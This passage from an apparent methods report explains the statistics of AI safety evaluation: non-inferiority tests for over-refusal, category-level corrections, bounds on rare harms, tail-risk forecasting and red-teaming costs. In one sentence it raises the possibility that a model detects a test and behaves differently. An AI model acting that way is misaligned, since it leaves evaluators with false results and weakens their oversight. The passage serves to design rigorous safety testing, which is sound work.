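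A test for a difference starts by assuming there is none, and a small study often fails to reject that assumption even when it is false. With 250 prompts per model, a doubling of over-refusal from 3% to 6% would be significant only 37% of the time. If a developer treated a non-significant result as proof of no harm, testing fewer prompts would make that proof easier to get.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model, a smaller version that is cheaper to run, performs as well as the original. None came with a limit, set in advance, on how large a difference would still count as equivalent. Safety reports also make claims of this kind. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card says the model "performs similarly" to its predecessor on safety and tone, though its score on one text safety test was 1.17 points worse. Whether that counts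 as similar depends on how large a decline is acceptable and how precisely the test measured it.

### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the new model raises over-refusal by at least a set margin. The team fixes this margin in advance as the largest rise it would accept, and the model passes only if the data rule out a rise that large. In a one-sided 5% test, this means that the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for the rise must be below the margin.

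If both models have the same true over-refusal rate p, and the margin is m, the number of harmless requests per model for 80% power is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²

The test is one-sided, so it uses a threshold of 1.645 instead of 1.96. With 3% over-refusal and a 1-point margin, n is 6.18 × 0.0582 / 0.0001, or about 3,600. Halving the margin to 0.5 points quadruples this to 14,400. With XSTest's 250 safe prompts, the smallest workable margin is about 3.8 points, so the new model could pass even if it refused twice as many harmless requests as the old one.

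*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a stricter one-sided threshold of 2.5%, which would raise the required number of prompts from 3,600 to about 4,600. Sending the same prompts to both models would lower that number. Singh applies the same formula, adapted for paired prompts, to claims of equivalence. These claims have to rule out a difference in both directions, so the model has to pass two tests. A study of the size the formula gives therefore has only about 60% power, and reaching 80% takes nearly 40% more prompts.

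The formula also assumes no true rise in over-refusal, which is optimistic for a change that makes a model more cautious. If the true rise is 0.3 points, it is only 0.7 points below the margin, and the study needs about 7,700 requests per model. If the true rise is 0.5 points, the study needs about 15,500 requests per model.

The table shows four possible results when each model receives 3,600 requests and the old model refuses 108. The categories follow *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026), which calls a result inconclusive when the interval crosses the margin.

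| Refusals by the new model | Observed rise, points | 90% interval | Conclusion with a 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 0.00 | −0.66 to 0.66 | Acceptable |
| 126 | 0.50 | −0.19 to 1.19 | Inconclusive, though an ordinary test would find no significant rise |
| 150 | 1.17 | 0.45 to 1.89 | Over-refusal rose, but perhaps by an acceptable amount |
| 190 | 2.28 | 1.51 to 3.05 | The rise is too large |

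A study with an inconclusive result needs more data. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of AI agents that must follow fixed policies, set a 10-point margin for lost performance in advance but had only 15 tasks. Four of its six versions failed the test only because their intervals were wider than the margin, which the paper attributes to low power.

In the running example, the developer would adopt the training only if the harm rate falls significantly and over-refusal passes its test. Because the developer requires both results, neither test needs a stricter threshold, but a good change is less likely to be adopted. If each test has 80% power and their errors are independent, a good change passes both only 64% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the team needs about 14,200 attempts and 4,900 harmless requests per model.

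These figures assume that harmless requests are independent, but translations and rewordings of the same request are not. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports attack success and over-refusal side by side, with 95% intervals that group all variants of each original prompt. Its averages across languages had intervals of about 1.5 to 4 points. Its English-only results were less precise because they came from at most 200 original prompts.

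### Justifying the margin

According to *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, a margin should come from the smallest difference of practical interest or from a tolerance someone has already stated. One way to find it is to weigh added refusals against harmful outputs prevented. Suppose that of every million requests to the model, 10,000 are harmless but sensitive, like those in the test, and 1,000 are attacks. A 1-point rise in over-refusal would then add 100 needless refusals, while cutting the harm rate from 2% to 1.5% would prevent five harmful outputs. The developer has to decide whether preventing one harmful output is worth 20 needless refusals, and the answer may be yes for weapons instructions but no for mild insults.

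Another approach comes from the US Food and Drug Administration, whose framework uses M1, the benefit that an established drug is known to provide, and M2, the largest part of that benefit that doctors could accept losing. If earlier training had cut over-refusal from 6% to 3%, M1 would be 3 percentage points, and the developer might accept losing at most a third of that gain, making M2 1 percentage point.

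Borrowing the margin itself from medicine is harder to defend. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) supports its choice of margin for an AI system by citing clinical trials with margins of 8 and 12 points. The 8-point trial tested whether children with pneumonia could take less of an antibiotic, measured by how many needed further treatment. For a model that refuses 3% of harmless requests, an 8-point margin would allow the rate to more than triple. Even 1 point is too wide for a model that starts at 0.47%, as Opus 5 did on Anthropic's consumer site. A margin of 0.2 points would suit it better but would require about 14,500 requests per model.

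A margin chosen after the results are known gives much weaker evidence, because someone can pick one just wide enough to pass. *PRISM* (2026) reports an analysis with a 7-point margin that a reviewer suggested after the main results were known, and labels it exploratory. A team that can't agree on a margin could follow Kaplan and report the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. For the second row of the results table above, that range is ±1.19 points, and readers can decide whether a rise that large would matter to them.

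### Splitting the budget across categories

An overall rate can stay the same while individual results change in opposite directions. Among 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, Singh found 145 with identical accuracy. In 128 of those, the two models got different questions right. A safety change could likewise leave over-refusal at 3% while the model starts refusing medical questions and stops refusing historical ones.

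Developers therefore want results by category, but a sample large enough for one comparison is far too small for ten. Suppose the team divides its 10,800 attempts per model equally among ten categories, and the training cuts the harm rate from 2% to 1.5% in every one. Each category then gets 1,080 attempts per model, which gives only 14% power to detect the reduction. On average, about two of the ten categories will appear to get worse.

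Splitting attempts equally across categories is also inefficient when harm rates differ. Detecting a 25% relative reduction takes about 17 times as many attempts in a category that starts at a 0.5% harm rate as in one that starts at 8%.

Testing several categories also raises the chance of a false positive. If the training had no effect, ten independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one significant difference about 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the ten categories has to meet a 0.5% threshold. This raises the difference required for significance from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors. To keep 80% power, the sample in each category has to grow by about 70%, from 10,800 to 18,300 attempts per model, for a total of 183,000 per model across all ten categories.

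Holm's method gives the same protection and never has less power. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by ten, the next smallest with 5% divided by nine, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results, rather than the chance of any false finding. Chandrahas's library offers both and applies them to every comparison made, including those the user doesn't intend to report. In a ranking of nine models, for example, it corrected for all 36 pairs, and three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant.

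### One main outcome, corrected tests or pooling

The team needs the fewest attempts if it chooses one main outcome in advance, usually the overall harm rate, and tests it at the full 5% level. The original 10,800 attempts are then enough, and the team reports results for each category with intervals but draws no firm conclusions from them. The team also has to fix each category's share of the attempts in advance, because a test with more drug questions and fewer fraud questions would have a different overall rate.

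A serious change in one category may not show up in the average. In Kaplan's preliminary run, which covered seven kinds of misaligned behaviour, two shifted clearly but the overall score did not move. A change in the average may also come mostly from one category. Anthropic traced most of the 1.67-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on harmful requests to illegal substances. If the 16 policy areas were equally large, this would mean a rise of at least 13 points in that area.

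Corrected tests suit a developer who must decide separately about each category, such as whether to keep an extra filter for weapons requests. The correction should cover only the categories relevant to those decisions, because testing three categories instead of ten raises the required sample size by about 33% rather than 70%.

A multilevel model is a compromise. It assumes that the true effects in different categories vary around a common average, and it estimates both the average and the spread from the data. It then moves each category's result towards the average:

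pooled estimate = average + [ τ² / (τ² + SE²) ] × (observed effect − average)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across categories, and SE is the standard error for one category. With 1,080 attempts per model, SE is about 0.56 points. If the average cut is 0.5 points and τ is 0.2, a category with an observed cut of 1.6 points gets a pooled estimate of about 0.6. If τ is 0.5, meaning the categories differ more, the estimate is about 1.0. Since starting rates vary, pooling proportional changes usually makes more sense than pooling percentage-point changes.

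Pooling makes noisy estimates more stable, but it can hide a real increase in harm in one category. With τ at 0.2, a category in which harm appeared to rise by 0.6 points would get a pooled estimate of a 0.4-point reduction. That is reasonable if the categories are alike and the rise was probably chance, but dangerous if the training left a specific gap, for example by making the model more likely to comply with harmful requests in one language. Ten categories are also too few to estimate τ well. A team could pool the routine categories and test the one or two most dangerous ones separately, with their own budgets.

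### Quoting only the largest drop

In the example with ten equal categories, at least one category would show a significant improvement in about 78% of studies. The largest significant cut would average about 1.5 percentage points, three times the true cut of 0.5. A developer who announced only that category would claim that training removed three quarters of its harmful outputs, when it removed one quarter.

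Low power in each category causes part of this exaggeration. Choosing the largest of ten results adds to it, because it favours categories where random error inflated the drop. Even if the training did nothing, about 22% of such studies would find a significant drop, of roughly 1.2 points or more, in at least one category. A Bonferroni correction would make these false findings rare, but its stricter threshold would make significant estimates of real effects even more exaggerated.

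Fresh data can correct the estimate. After the preliminary run, Kaplan chose the two behaviours with the clearest shifts and wrote new questions for both. On self-interested behaviour, harmful training had lowered the share of good answers by about 18 percentage points in the first run, with an interval from 7 to 30. On the new questions, the drop was 12 points, with an interval from 8 to 17. A red team that finds a striking result in one category can likewise write new attacks for that category and publish both estimates.

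## Planning for harms too rare to compare

A separate budget for the most dangerous categories helps only if the attacks produce enough harmful outputs to compare. Suppose the developer in the running example expects a harm rate of about 1 in 10,000 in one such category. Detecting a 25% reduction would take about 2.2 million attempts per model, and detecting a 50% reduction about 470,000. If the expected rate were 1 in 100,000, both figures would be ten times as large.

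The developer could instead try to show that the new model's harm rate is below a chosen limit. If 30,000 attempts on the model produce no harmful output, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. That may be enough for a decision about release, but the result can't show whether the new training helped, because the old model might have passed the same test.

### The rule of three

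If a model's harm rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts produce no harmful output is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, at least one harmful output would have appeared more than 95% of the time.

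Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to use this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a damaged blood vessel. They found upper bounds ranging from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, and called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend an operation based on one such series. If a red team runs AdvBench's 520 prompts and gets no harmful outputs, the upper bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. After 100,000 attempts with no harmful outputs, the bound is 3 in 100,000, which would still allow 300 harmful outputs in 10 million attacks.

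A bound depends on the size of the test as well as the safety of the model. If one model passes 520 attempts and another passes 2,100, their bounds are 0.57% and 0.14%, even if the models are identical. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives another reason the rule is hard to use for comparing interventions: it is no longer simple once the data contain any events.

A plan that allows no harmful outputs can also easily fail a model that meets the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the model's true rate is 1 in 30,000. Although that rate is only a third of the limit, 63% of studies with 30,000 attempts would produce at least one harmful output. The team can make the test more reliable by running more attempts and allowing a few harmful outputs.

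| Harmful outputs allowed | Attempts needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1 in 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 37% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 53% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 65% |
| 4 | 92,000 | 81% |

In every row, a model whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 passes only 5% of the time.

The bound is weaker when attempts are related, and a clean result gives no information about how closely related they are. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials*, which pools three dental trials, therefore calculates the bound for assumed correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. A red team could do the same. For 100,000 clean attempts from 1,000 templates, the bound is 3 in 100,000 if the attempts are independent, roughly 33 in 100,000 if the correlation is 0.1, and 300 in 100,000 if it is 1.

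The rule of three also doesn't account for anything the team already knew. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a dye for medical scans that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new dye has caused none in 167 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's rate. Assuming that the new dye is probably about as risky as the old one, Winkler and colleagues get an upper limit of 0.11%. But when they tried several standard ways of assuming nothing, the limit ranged from almost zero to 1.8%. With no events in the data, the starting assumption largely determines the answer, so a team that uses one should publish it.

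### How far a clean result should change beliefs

Kaur, whose audit found common test suites too small to compare models with low harm rates, also calculates how much a clean result says about a single model. The calculation compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the model has an elevated harm rate, p. Under the second, it has an acceptable rate, rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

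likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by this ratio gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 0.1 cuts the odds to a tenth of their prior value, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose a team considers the two hypotheses equally likely, sets r at one half, and gets a clean result from 520 attempts. If the elevated rate is 1%, the ratio is 0.07, and the probability of elevated risk falls from 50% to 7%. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%. At 0.01%, the probability falls only to 49%. As the harm gets rarer, the ratio approaches 1, because a model with elevated risk becomes almost as likely to pass as an acceptable one.

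For low harm rates, the number of clean attempts needed to bring the ratio down to a target τ (tau) is approximately:

n = −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

With a fixed budget of N attempts, the same formula gives the lowest elevated rate at which a clean result can reach the target:

p_min = −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

For 100,000 attempts, a factor-of-two change in the odds (τ = 0.5) and a halving of risk (r = 0.5), the threshold rate is 0.693 / 50,000, or about 1.4 in 100,000. If the harm is rarer than that, even 100,000 attempts with no harm can't halve the odds that risk is elevated.

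The table combines Kaur's figures with the requirement for detecting a difference. The first four rows are for one model with no harmful outputs.

| Aim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of elevated risk | 140 | 1,400 | 14,000 | 140,000 |
| Rule out the rate with 95% confidence | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 460 | 4,600 | 46,000 | 460,000 |
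| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 920 | 9,200 | 92,000 | 920,000 |
| Detect a halving with 80% power, per model | 4,700 | 47,000 | 470,000 | 4.7 million |

AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough for the first three aims at a rate of 1 in 100, but far too few to detect a halving of that rate. The second row is a weaker standard than it may seem, because ruling out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence cuts the odds of 1% against 0.5% by a factor of only about 4.5.

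When harm is very rare, one harmful output can be more informative than a clean result. If 520 attempts are used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, one harmful output multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54. This is a larger shift than that from a clean result, which multiplies the odds by 0.77. If the rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, one harmful output favours the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would probably have produced about five.

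### Setting the required factor

Kaur derives the target from the costs of the two possible errors. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost when the odds of elevated risk are at most 1/L. The odds after the test are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the target is:

τ = 1 / (L × prior odds)

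If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the team needs about 92,000 clean attempts. If the team initially puts the probability of elevated risk at only 10%, it needs about 48,000.

This stricter standard also raises the limit on what 100,000 attempts can establish, from 1.4 to about 9 in 100,000. The choice of r makes less difference. Even if the acceptable model never produced harm, the limit for a factor of two would fall only to 0.7 in 100,000.

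The argument assumes that attempts are approximately independent and that the scoring rule is fixed. If attempts are related, an unsafe model is more likely to produce a clean result, which raises the limit further. A judge that also flags borderline replies may flag enough outputs to make a category testable, but the team would then be bounding a broader kind of harm than the one it was worried about.

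Kaur doesn't claim that any particular category of harm is below the limit, because the true rates for the most catastrophic ones are mostly unmeasured. A clean result also applies only to the kinds of attack tested. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user requests and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. The real requests came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the tests resemble real attacks.

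### Procedures that separate safe from unsafe models

One way around the limit is a test that unsafe models nearly always fail and acceptable ones nearly always pass. Suppose an expert's adaptive campaign, counted as one attempt, succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is nine times as likely with an acceptable model, so it cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth. If a fixed set of prompts had harm rates of 0.1% for unsafe models and 0.05% for acceptable ones, it would take about 4,400 attempts with no harm to cut the odds as much. Three independent failed campaigns would cut them by a factor of more than 700.

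How much evidence a campaign's failure provides depends on its success rates against both unsafe and acceptable models, so a high harm rate under attack is not enough to determine it. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failures provide less evidence than one failure in the first example. If it succeeds equally often against both, a failure provides no evidence.

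Kaur chose these percentages for illustration, and real ones are hard to obtain. A team can estimate the first by running the campaign on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. If all ten of ten campaigns succeed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 26%. A failed campaign might then cut the odds by a factor of only 3.5, assuming a 10% success rate against acceptable models. Estimating the second percentage requires models already known to be acceptable. Both estimates would also be misleading if the new model detected the test and behaved differently from the reference model.

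This approach can greatly reduce the number of attempts, but much of the work shifts to finding good reference models. It also tests whether a skilled attacker can get the harmful output at all, whereas a harm rate measures how often that output will occur in use. According to Kaur, the most important open question for these limits is how well adaptive testing performs on rare harms.

### Extrapolating from repeated attempts

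Another approach is to measure how often each request produces harmful output and extrapolate to more attempts, since a single reply can miss harmful output that appears over many. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B without any jailbreak. With one reply to each, 1.6% of the requests produced harmful output. With 10,000 replies to each, 74% did so at least once.

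SABER, a method that Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predicts this kind of growth. It estimates the share of requests that will succeed at least once in N attempts. A request with success probability θ (theta) resists all N attempts with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. SABER assumes that these success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of requests that still resist is then proportional to N^(−α), where α (alpha) describes how many requests have success probabilities close to zero. A team that has made n attempts per request can predict:

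share resisting N attempts = share resisting n attempts × (n/N)^α

If 40% of requests resist 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20% should resist 1,000. A simpler method based on each request's observed success rate would predict that all 40% will resist forever.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests, with 12 combinations of attack method, model and judge. When it used 100 attempts to predict results for 1,000, SABER was wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. Its largest average error was about 6 points, and it underestimated more often than it overestimated. They also found that, with a fixed total of 10,000 attempts, making about ten on each of 1,000 requests gave the most precise estimate of α.

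These are good results for a tenfold extrapolation, but the harms weren't rare. In all 12 combinations, more than 70% of requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts. The beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine combinations, was marginal in one and failed in two. The distribution also implies that every request will eventually succeed. Feng and colleagues offer a version in which some requests never succeed, but a limited test can hardly distinguish those from requests that succeed very rarely. By the rule of three, a request that has failed on all 100 attempts could still succeed up to 3% of the time.

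### Forecasting the most dangerous request

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast a model's behaviour across more requests, rather than over more attempts at each request. They measure the probability that each request in a small test produces a given behaviour, then use those measurements to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

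The forecast uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern for transformed probabilities and fit a straight line to the ten highest values. Under this fit, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in requests.

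For example, suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has a success probability of 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, the highest probability will be about 1 in 460 among 10,000 requests and 1 in 60 among 100,000. If the true probability for 1,000 requests were half as large, the forecast for 100,000 would fall by nearly two thirds, to about 1 in 160.

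In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts of the highest probability among 1,000 requests, based on a sample of 100, were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts for 90,000 requests, based on 900, were that close 86% of the time. But the average error across the main tests was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were much further off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities.

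Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful text, which takes little compute but misses replies that give the same information in other words. A smaller test counted any reply that contained a telltale keyword. Its forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and they were right about whether the highest probability would exceed 50% in three out of four cases.

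The method assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000. Going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would require a factor of a million, and they expect the pattern to continue that far but didn't test it. A developer could at least fit the line to 1,000 requests and check the forecast against 10,000 before relying on it. If the forecast fails this check, it can't support a safety claim. Even if it passes, larger extrapolations still assume that the tail keeps its shape.

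### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

Both kinds of forecast need success probabilities that may be too small to measure by ordinary sampling. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a set of 500 replies would contain no harmful output 95% of the time. Importance sampling instead draws replies from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful output more often. It then weights each harmful reply by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the copy would. If 50 of 500 replies are harmful and each has a weight of 0.001, the estimate for the original model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

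Angell and colleagues used this method to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies, 10 to 20 times fewer than ordinary sampling needs. It can measure the probability of any reply the judge considers harmful, so a forecast doesn't have to rely on one exact text. Kaur's limit doesn't apply directly, because the weights provide information that a plain count of successes and failures doesn't. However, the method requires access to the model's weights, which most outside testers don't have.

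An accurate estimate of the probability of harm for one wording of a request can still be a poor guide to the risk in actual use. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could change this probability by several orders of magnitude, in one case from 1 in 5,000 to 45%. They then used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest risks among the rest. The predictions were reliable, but the remaining group was only a little over twice as large as the one used to make them.

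In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. For one class of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the training of the altered copy. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

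The accuracy checks used small models, fixed prompts and events whose true probabilities could be calculated independently, such as whether particular words appeared. Harmful behaviour can take many more forms. If the altered copy rarely produces one of the original model's more likely kinds of harmful reply, most estimates will be too low, and an occasional one will be far too high. A developer can check for this on more common harms, where ordinary sampling gives a reliable answer, but can't confirm that the copy covers every form of the rarest harms.

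## Deciding whether a larger evaluation is worth its cost

Comparing two models with 10,800 attempts each takes 21,600 attempts. At prices published in 2025 and 2026, that could cost from about $1,400 to more than $100,000. A developer can decide whether to pay by comparing the price with the value of the mistakes the attempts would prevent.

### What an attempt costs

A simple cost model adds up five items:

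total cost = set-up + attempts × (model calls + judging) + human labels + expert hours + delay

Automated attacks on a chat model are cheap. *AMT-X* (2026), a system in which one model attacks another over several turns, cost an estimated 6.7 cents per attack, about two thirds of which went to the models under attack. Judging the replies can cost more than the attacks. In *AutoRISE* (2026), another automated attacker, three judges scored every reply and accounted for 54% to 72% of the spending.

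AI agents cost more to test because each attempt takes many steps. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, almost exactly the number of attempts in the running example. In *AIRTBench* (2025), where language models attempted red-team challenges on their own, the average run cost from $0.13 to $6.70, depending on the model. Failed runs tended to cost more than successful ones, and the most expensive cost $133. When the harm rate is 2%, nearly all attempts fail, so a planner should base the budget on the cost of a failed attempt.

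Public contests can also collect many human attempts for little prize money. The one in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) drew about 1.8 million attempts for $171,800 in prizes. A later one, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), drew 272,000 attempts for $40,000. But the prize totals exclude the cost of model calls, the platform and staff, and the second contest's attempts came from only 464 people.

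Red-teamers paid by the hour cost more. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public demo in which volunteers made more than 300,000 attempts in about 3,700 hours, or roughly 81 an hour. Mercor's job listing for an *AI Safety Red Teamer* offers $70 to $84 an hour, or about $1 an attempt at that pace.

| Kind of attempt | Source of the price | Price each | Price of 21,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
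| Automated conversation | *AMT-X* | $0.067 | $1,400 |
| Contest entry, prizes only | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | $0.10 | $2,100 |
| Contest entry, prizes only | Dziemian and colleagues | $0.15 | $3,200 |
| Chat by a paid red-teamer | Anthropic and Mercor | $0.86 to $1.04 | $19,000 to $22,000 |
| Agent run, leaderboard average | Hugging Face | $1.84 | $40,000 |
| Agent run, costly model | *AIRTBench* | $6.70 | $145,000 |

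None of these prices applies if one attempt is a whole campaign by an expert. Before the demo, 183 people had spent at least 3,000 hours attacking an earlier version of the same defence, or about 16 hours each. At Mercor's rates, each campaign would have cost more than $1,100.

Ordinary human labels cost about as much as automated attempts. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, each human label cost 8.3 cents and each label from a language model cost 0.1 cents. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports 28 seconds per post at $15 an hour, or about 12 cents per label. At these prices, people could check the roughly 850 replies that the imperfect judge flagged in the running example for $100 or less. Specialists spending two minutes on each reply at Mercor's rates would cost $2,000 to $2,400.

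Delay also adds to the cost of a larger evaluation. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers now get days instead of weeks before a release, and they often share a single connection with a usage cap. Under a cap of 1,000 attempts a day, 21,600 attempts would take about three weeks. If a safeguard that works is worth $1,000 a week, that wait gives up $3,000 of protection, more than the attempts might cost. In medicine, *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence* also treats the delay in acting on results as an opportunity cost of further research.

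Set-up is sometimes the largest cost. One evaluation company told Axios that a harder hacking test would mean buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

### Diminishing returns

Cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, but halving the standard error takes four times as many attempts. In the running example, reducing it from 0.18 to 0.09 percentage points would take 43,200 attempts per model instead of 10,800, or 64,800 more across the two models. The extra attempts would cost $3,240 at 5 cents each, or $64,800 at $1 each.

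Choosing a power target involves a milder version of this trade-off. In a trial invented by Altoè and colleagues, lowering power from 80% to 60% cut the sample by 37% but increased exaggeration. They suggest weighing the chance of extra funding, the practical consequences of an overestimate, and whether the study is exploratory or meant to settle the question.

In the running example, the same step reduces the sample from 10,800 to about 6,700 attempts per model. This saves about $400 at 5 cents an attempt and $8,100 at $1. Before accepting either saving, a developer would want to know the cost of the lost accuracy in dollars, which neither power nor the exaggeration ratio measures.

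Bacchetti (2010), in *Current sample size conventions*, argues that the 80% power standard encourages researchers to ignore cost. A study's value rises steeply with sample size at first and then flattens, but the standard classes studies below 80% power as inadequate and those above it as sound. Because of this flattening, halving a sample always keeps more than half of the study's value.

### Pricing the information

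Value-of-information analysis estimates a study's worth from how much it would improve decisions. Suppose the new safety training is equally likely to cut the harm rate from 2% to 1.5% or to do nothing. Assume for illustration that a real cut is worth $50,000 to the developer and that adopting the training costs $25,000.

1. **Value the decision without a study.** Adopting the training gains $25,000 if the cut is real and loses $25,000 if it isn't. At even odds, the expected gain is zero, the same as leaving the training out.
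2. **Value perfect knowledge.** A developer who knew the truth would adopt only training that works, gaining $25,000 half the time. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth $12,500. As *Using value of information methods to determine the optimal sample size* explains, this is the upper limit on what any study could be worth.
3. **Choose a rule for acting on the results.** Here the developer adopts the training if the observed cut exceeds 0.25 points, halfway between the two possibilities.
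4. **Calculate how often the rule leads to adoption.** With 500 attempts per model, the standard error is 0.83 points if the cut is real, so the cutoff is 0.30 standard errors below the true value, and the developer adopts 62% of the time. If the training does nothing, the standard error is 0.89 points, the cutoff is 0.28 standard errors above zero, and the developer adopts 39% of the time.
5. **Calculate the value of the study.** Each correct adoption gains $25,000 and each mistaken one loses $25,000, and each possibility has a probability of one half. The study is worth $12,500 × (0.62 − 0.39), or about $2,900.
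6. **Subtract the cost of the study.** *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* calls the result the expected net benefit of sampling.

| Attempts per model | Adopts if the cut is real | Adopts if it isn't | Value of the study | Net value at 5 cents an attempt | Net value at $1 an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 62% | 39% | $2,900 | $2,800 | $1,900 |
| 2,000 | 73% | 29% | $5,500 | $5,300 | $1,500 |
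| 10,800 | 92% | 9% | $10,300 | $9,200 | −$11,300 |

The largest of the three studies is the best value if each attempt costs less than about 27 cents. The middle one is best between 27 and 88 cents, and the smallest is best from 88 cents to about $2.87, even though its power is only 9%. Above $2.87, none of them is worth running.

If the developer can choose any sample size, the best choice is about 18,000 attempts per model when each attempt costs 5 cents, and about 900 when each costs $1. Even at 5 cents, quadrupling the 10,800 attempts per model to halve the standard error would cost $3,240 and add only $2,100 of value. The larger study would be worth about $12,400, close to the $12,500 limit. Moving from 60% to 80% power adds about $1,400 of value, so it is worthwhile only if attempts cost less than about 17 cents each.

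*Pharmacist-led management of chronic pain in primary care* shows the same pattern for a real trial. With more patients, the expected cost rose in a straight line while the benefits levelled off. For one comparison, the best size was 780 patients per group if a year of healthy life was worth £20,000, and 690 if it was worth £30,000.

The plausible effect size determines how many attempts a reliable answer takes, and therefore its cost. Whether the answer is worth that cost depends on the stakes. A sample size formula accounts for the effect size but not for the stakes or the price of an attempt, so it gives 10,800 attempts per model whether each one costs a cent or $100.

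### Acting without statistical significance

A study with 9% power can be worth its cost because the developer in this example doesn't wait for a significant result. If it did, it would adopt real improvements only 9% of the time after a 500-attempt study, and the study's value would fall from $2,900 to about $800. The value of a 10,800-attempt study would fall only from $10,300 to $9,700.

*Test & Roll* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for marketing tests. The most profitable tests are often much smaller than power calculations recommend, because a large difference is easy to detect and choosing the worse option costs little when the difference is small. *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* argues that health services should choose the treatment with the higher average net benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant.

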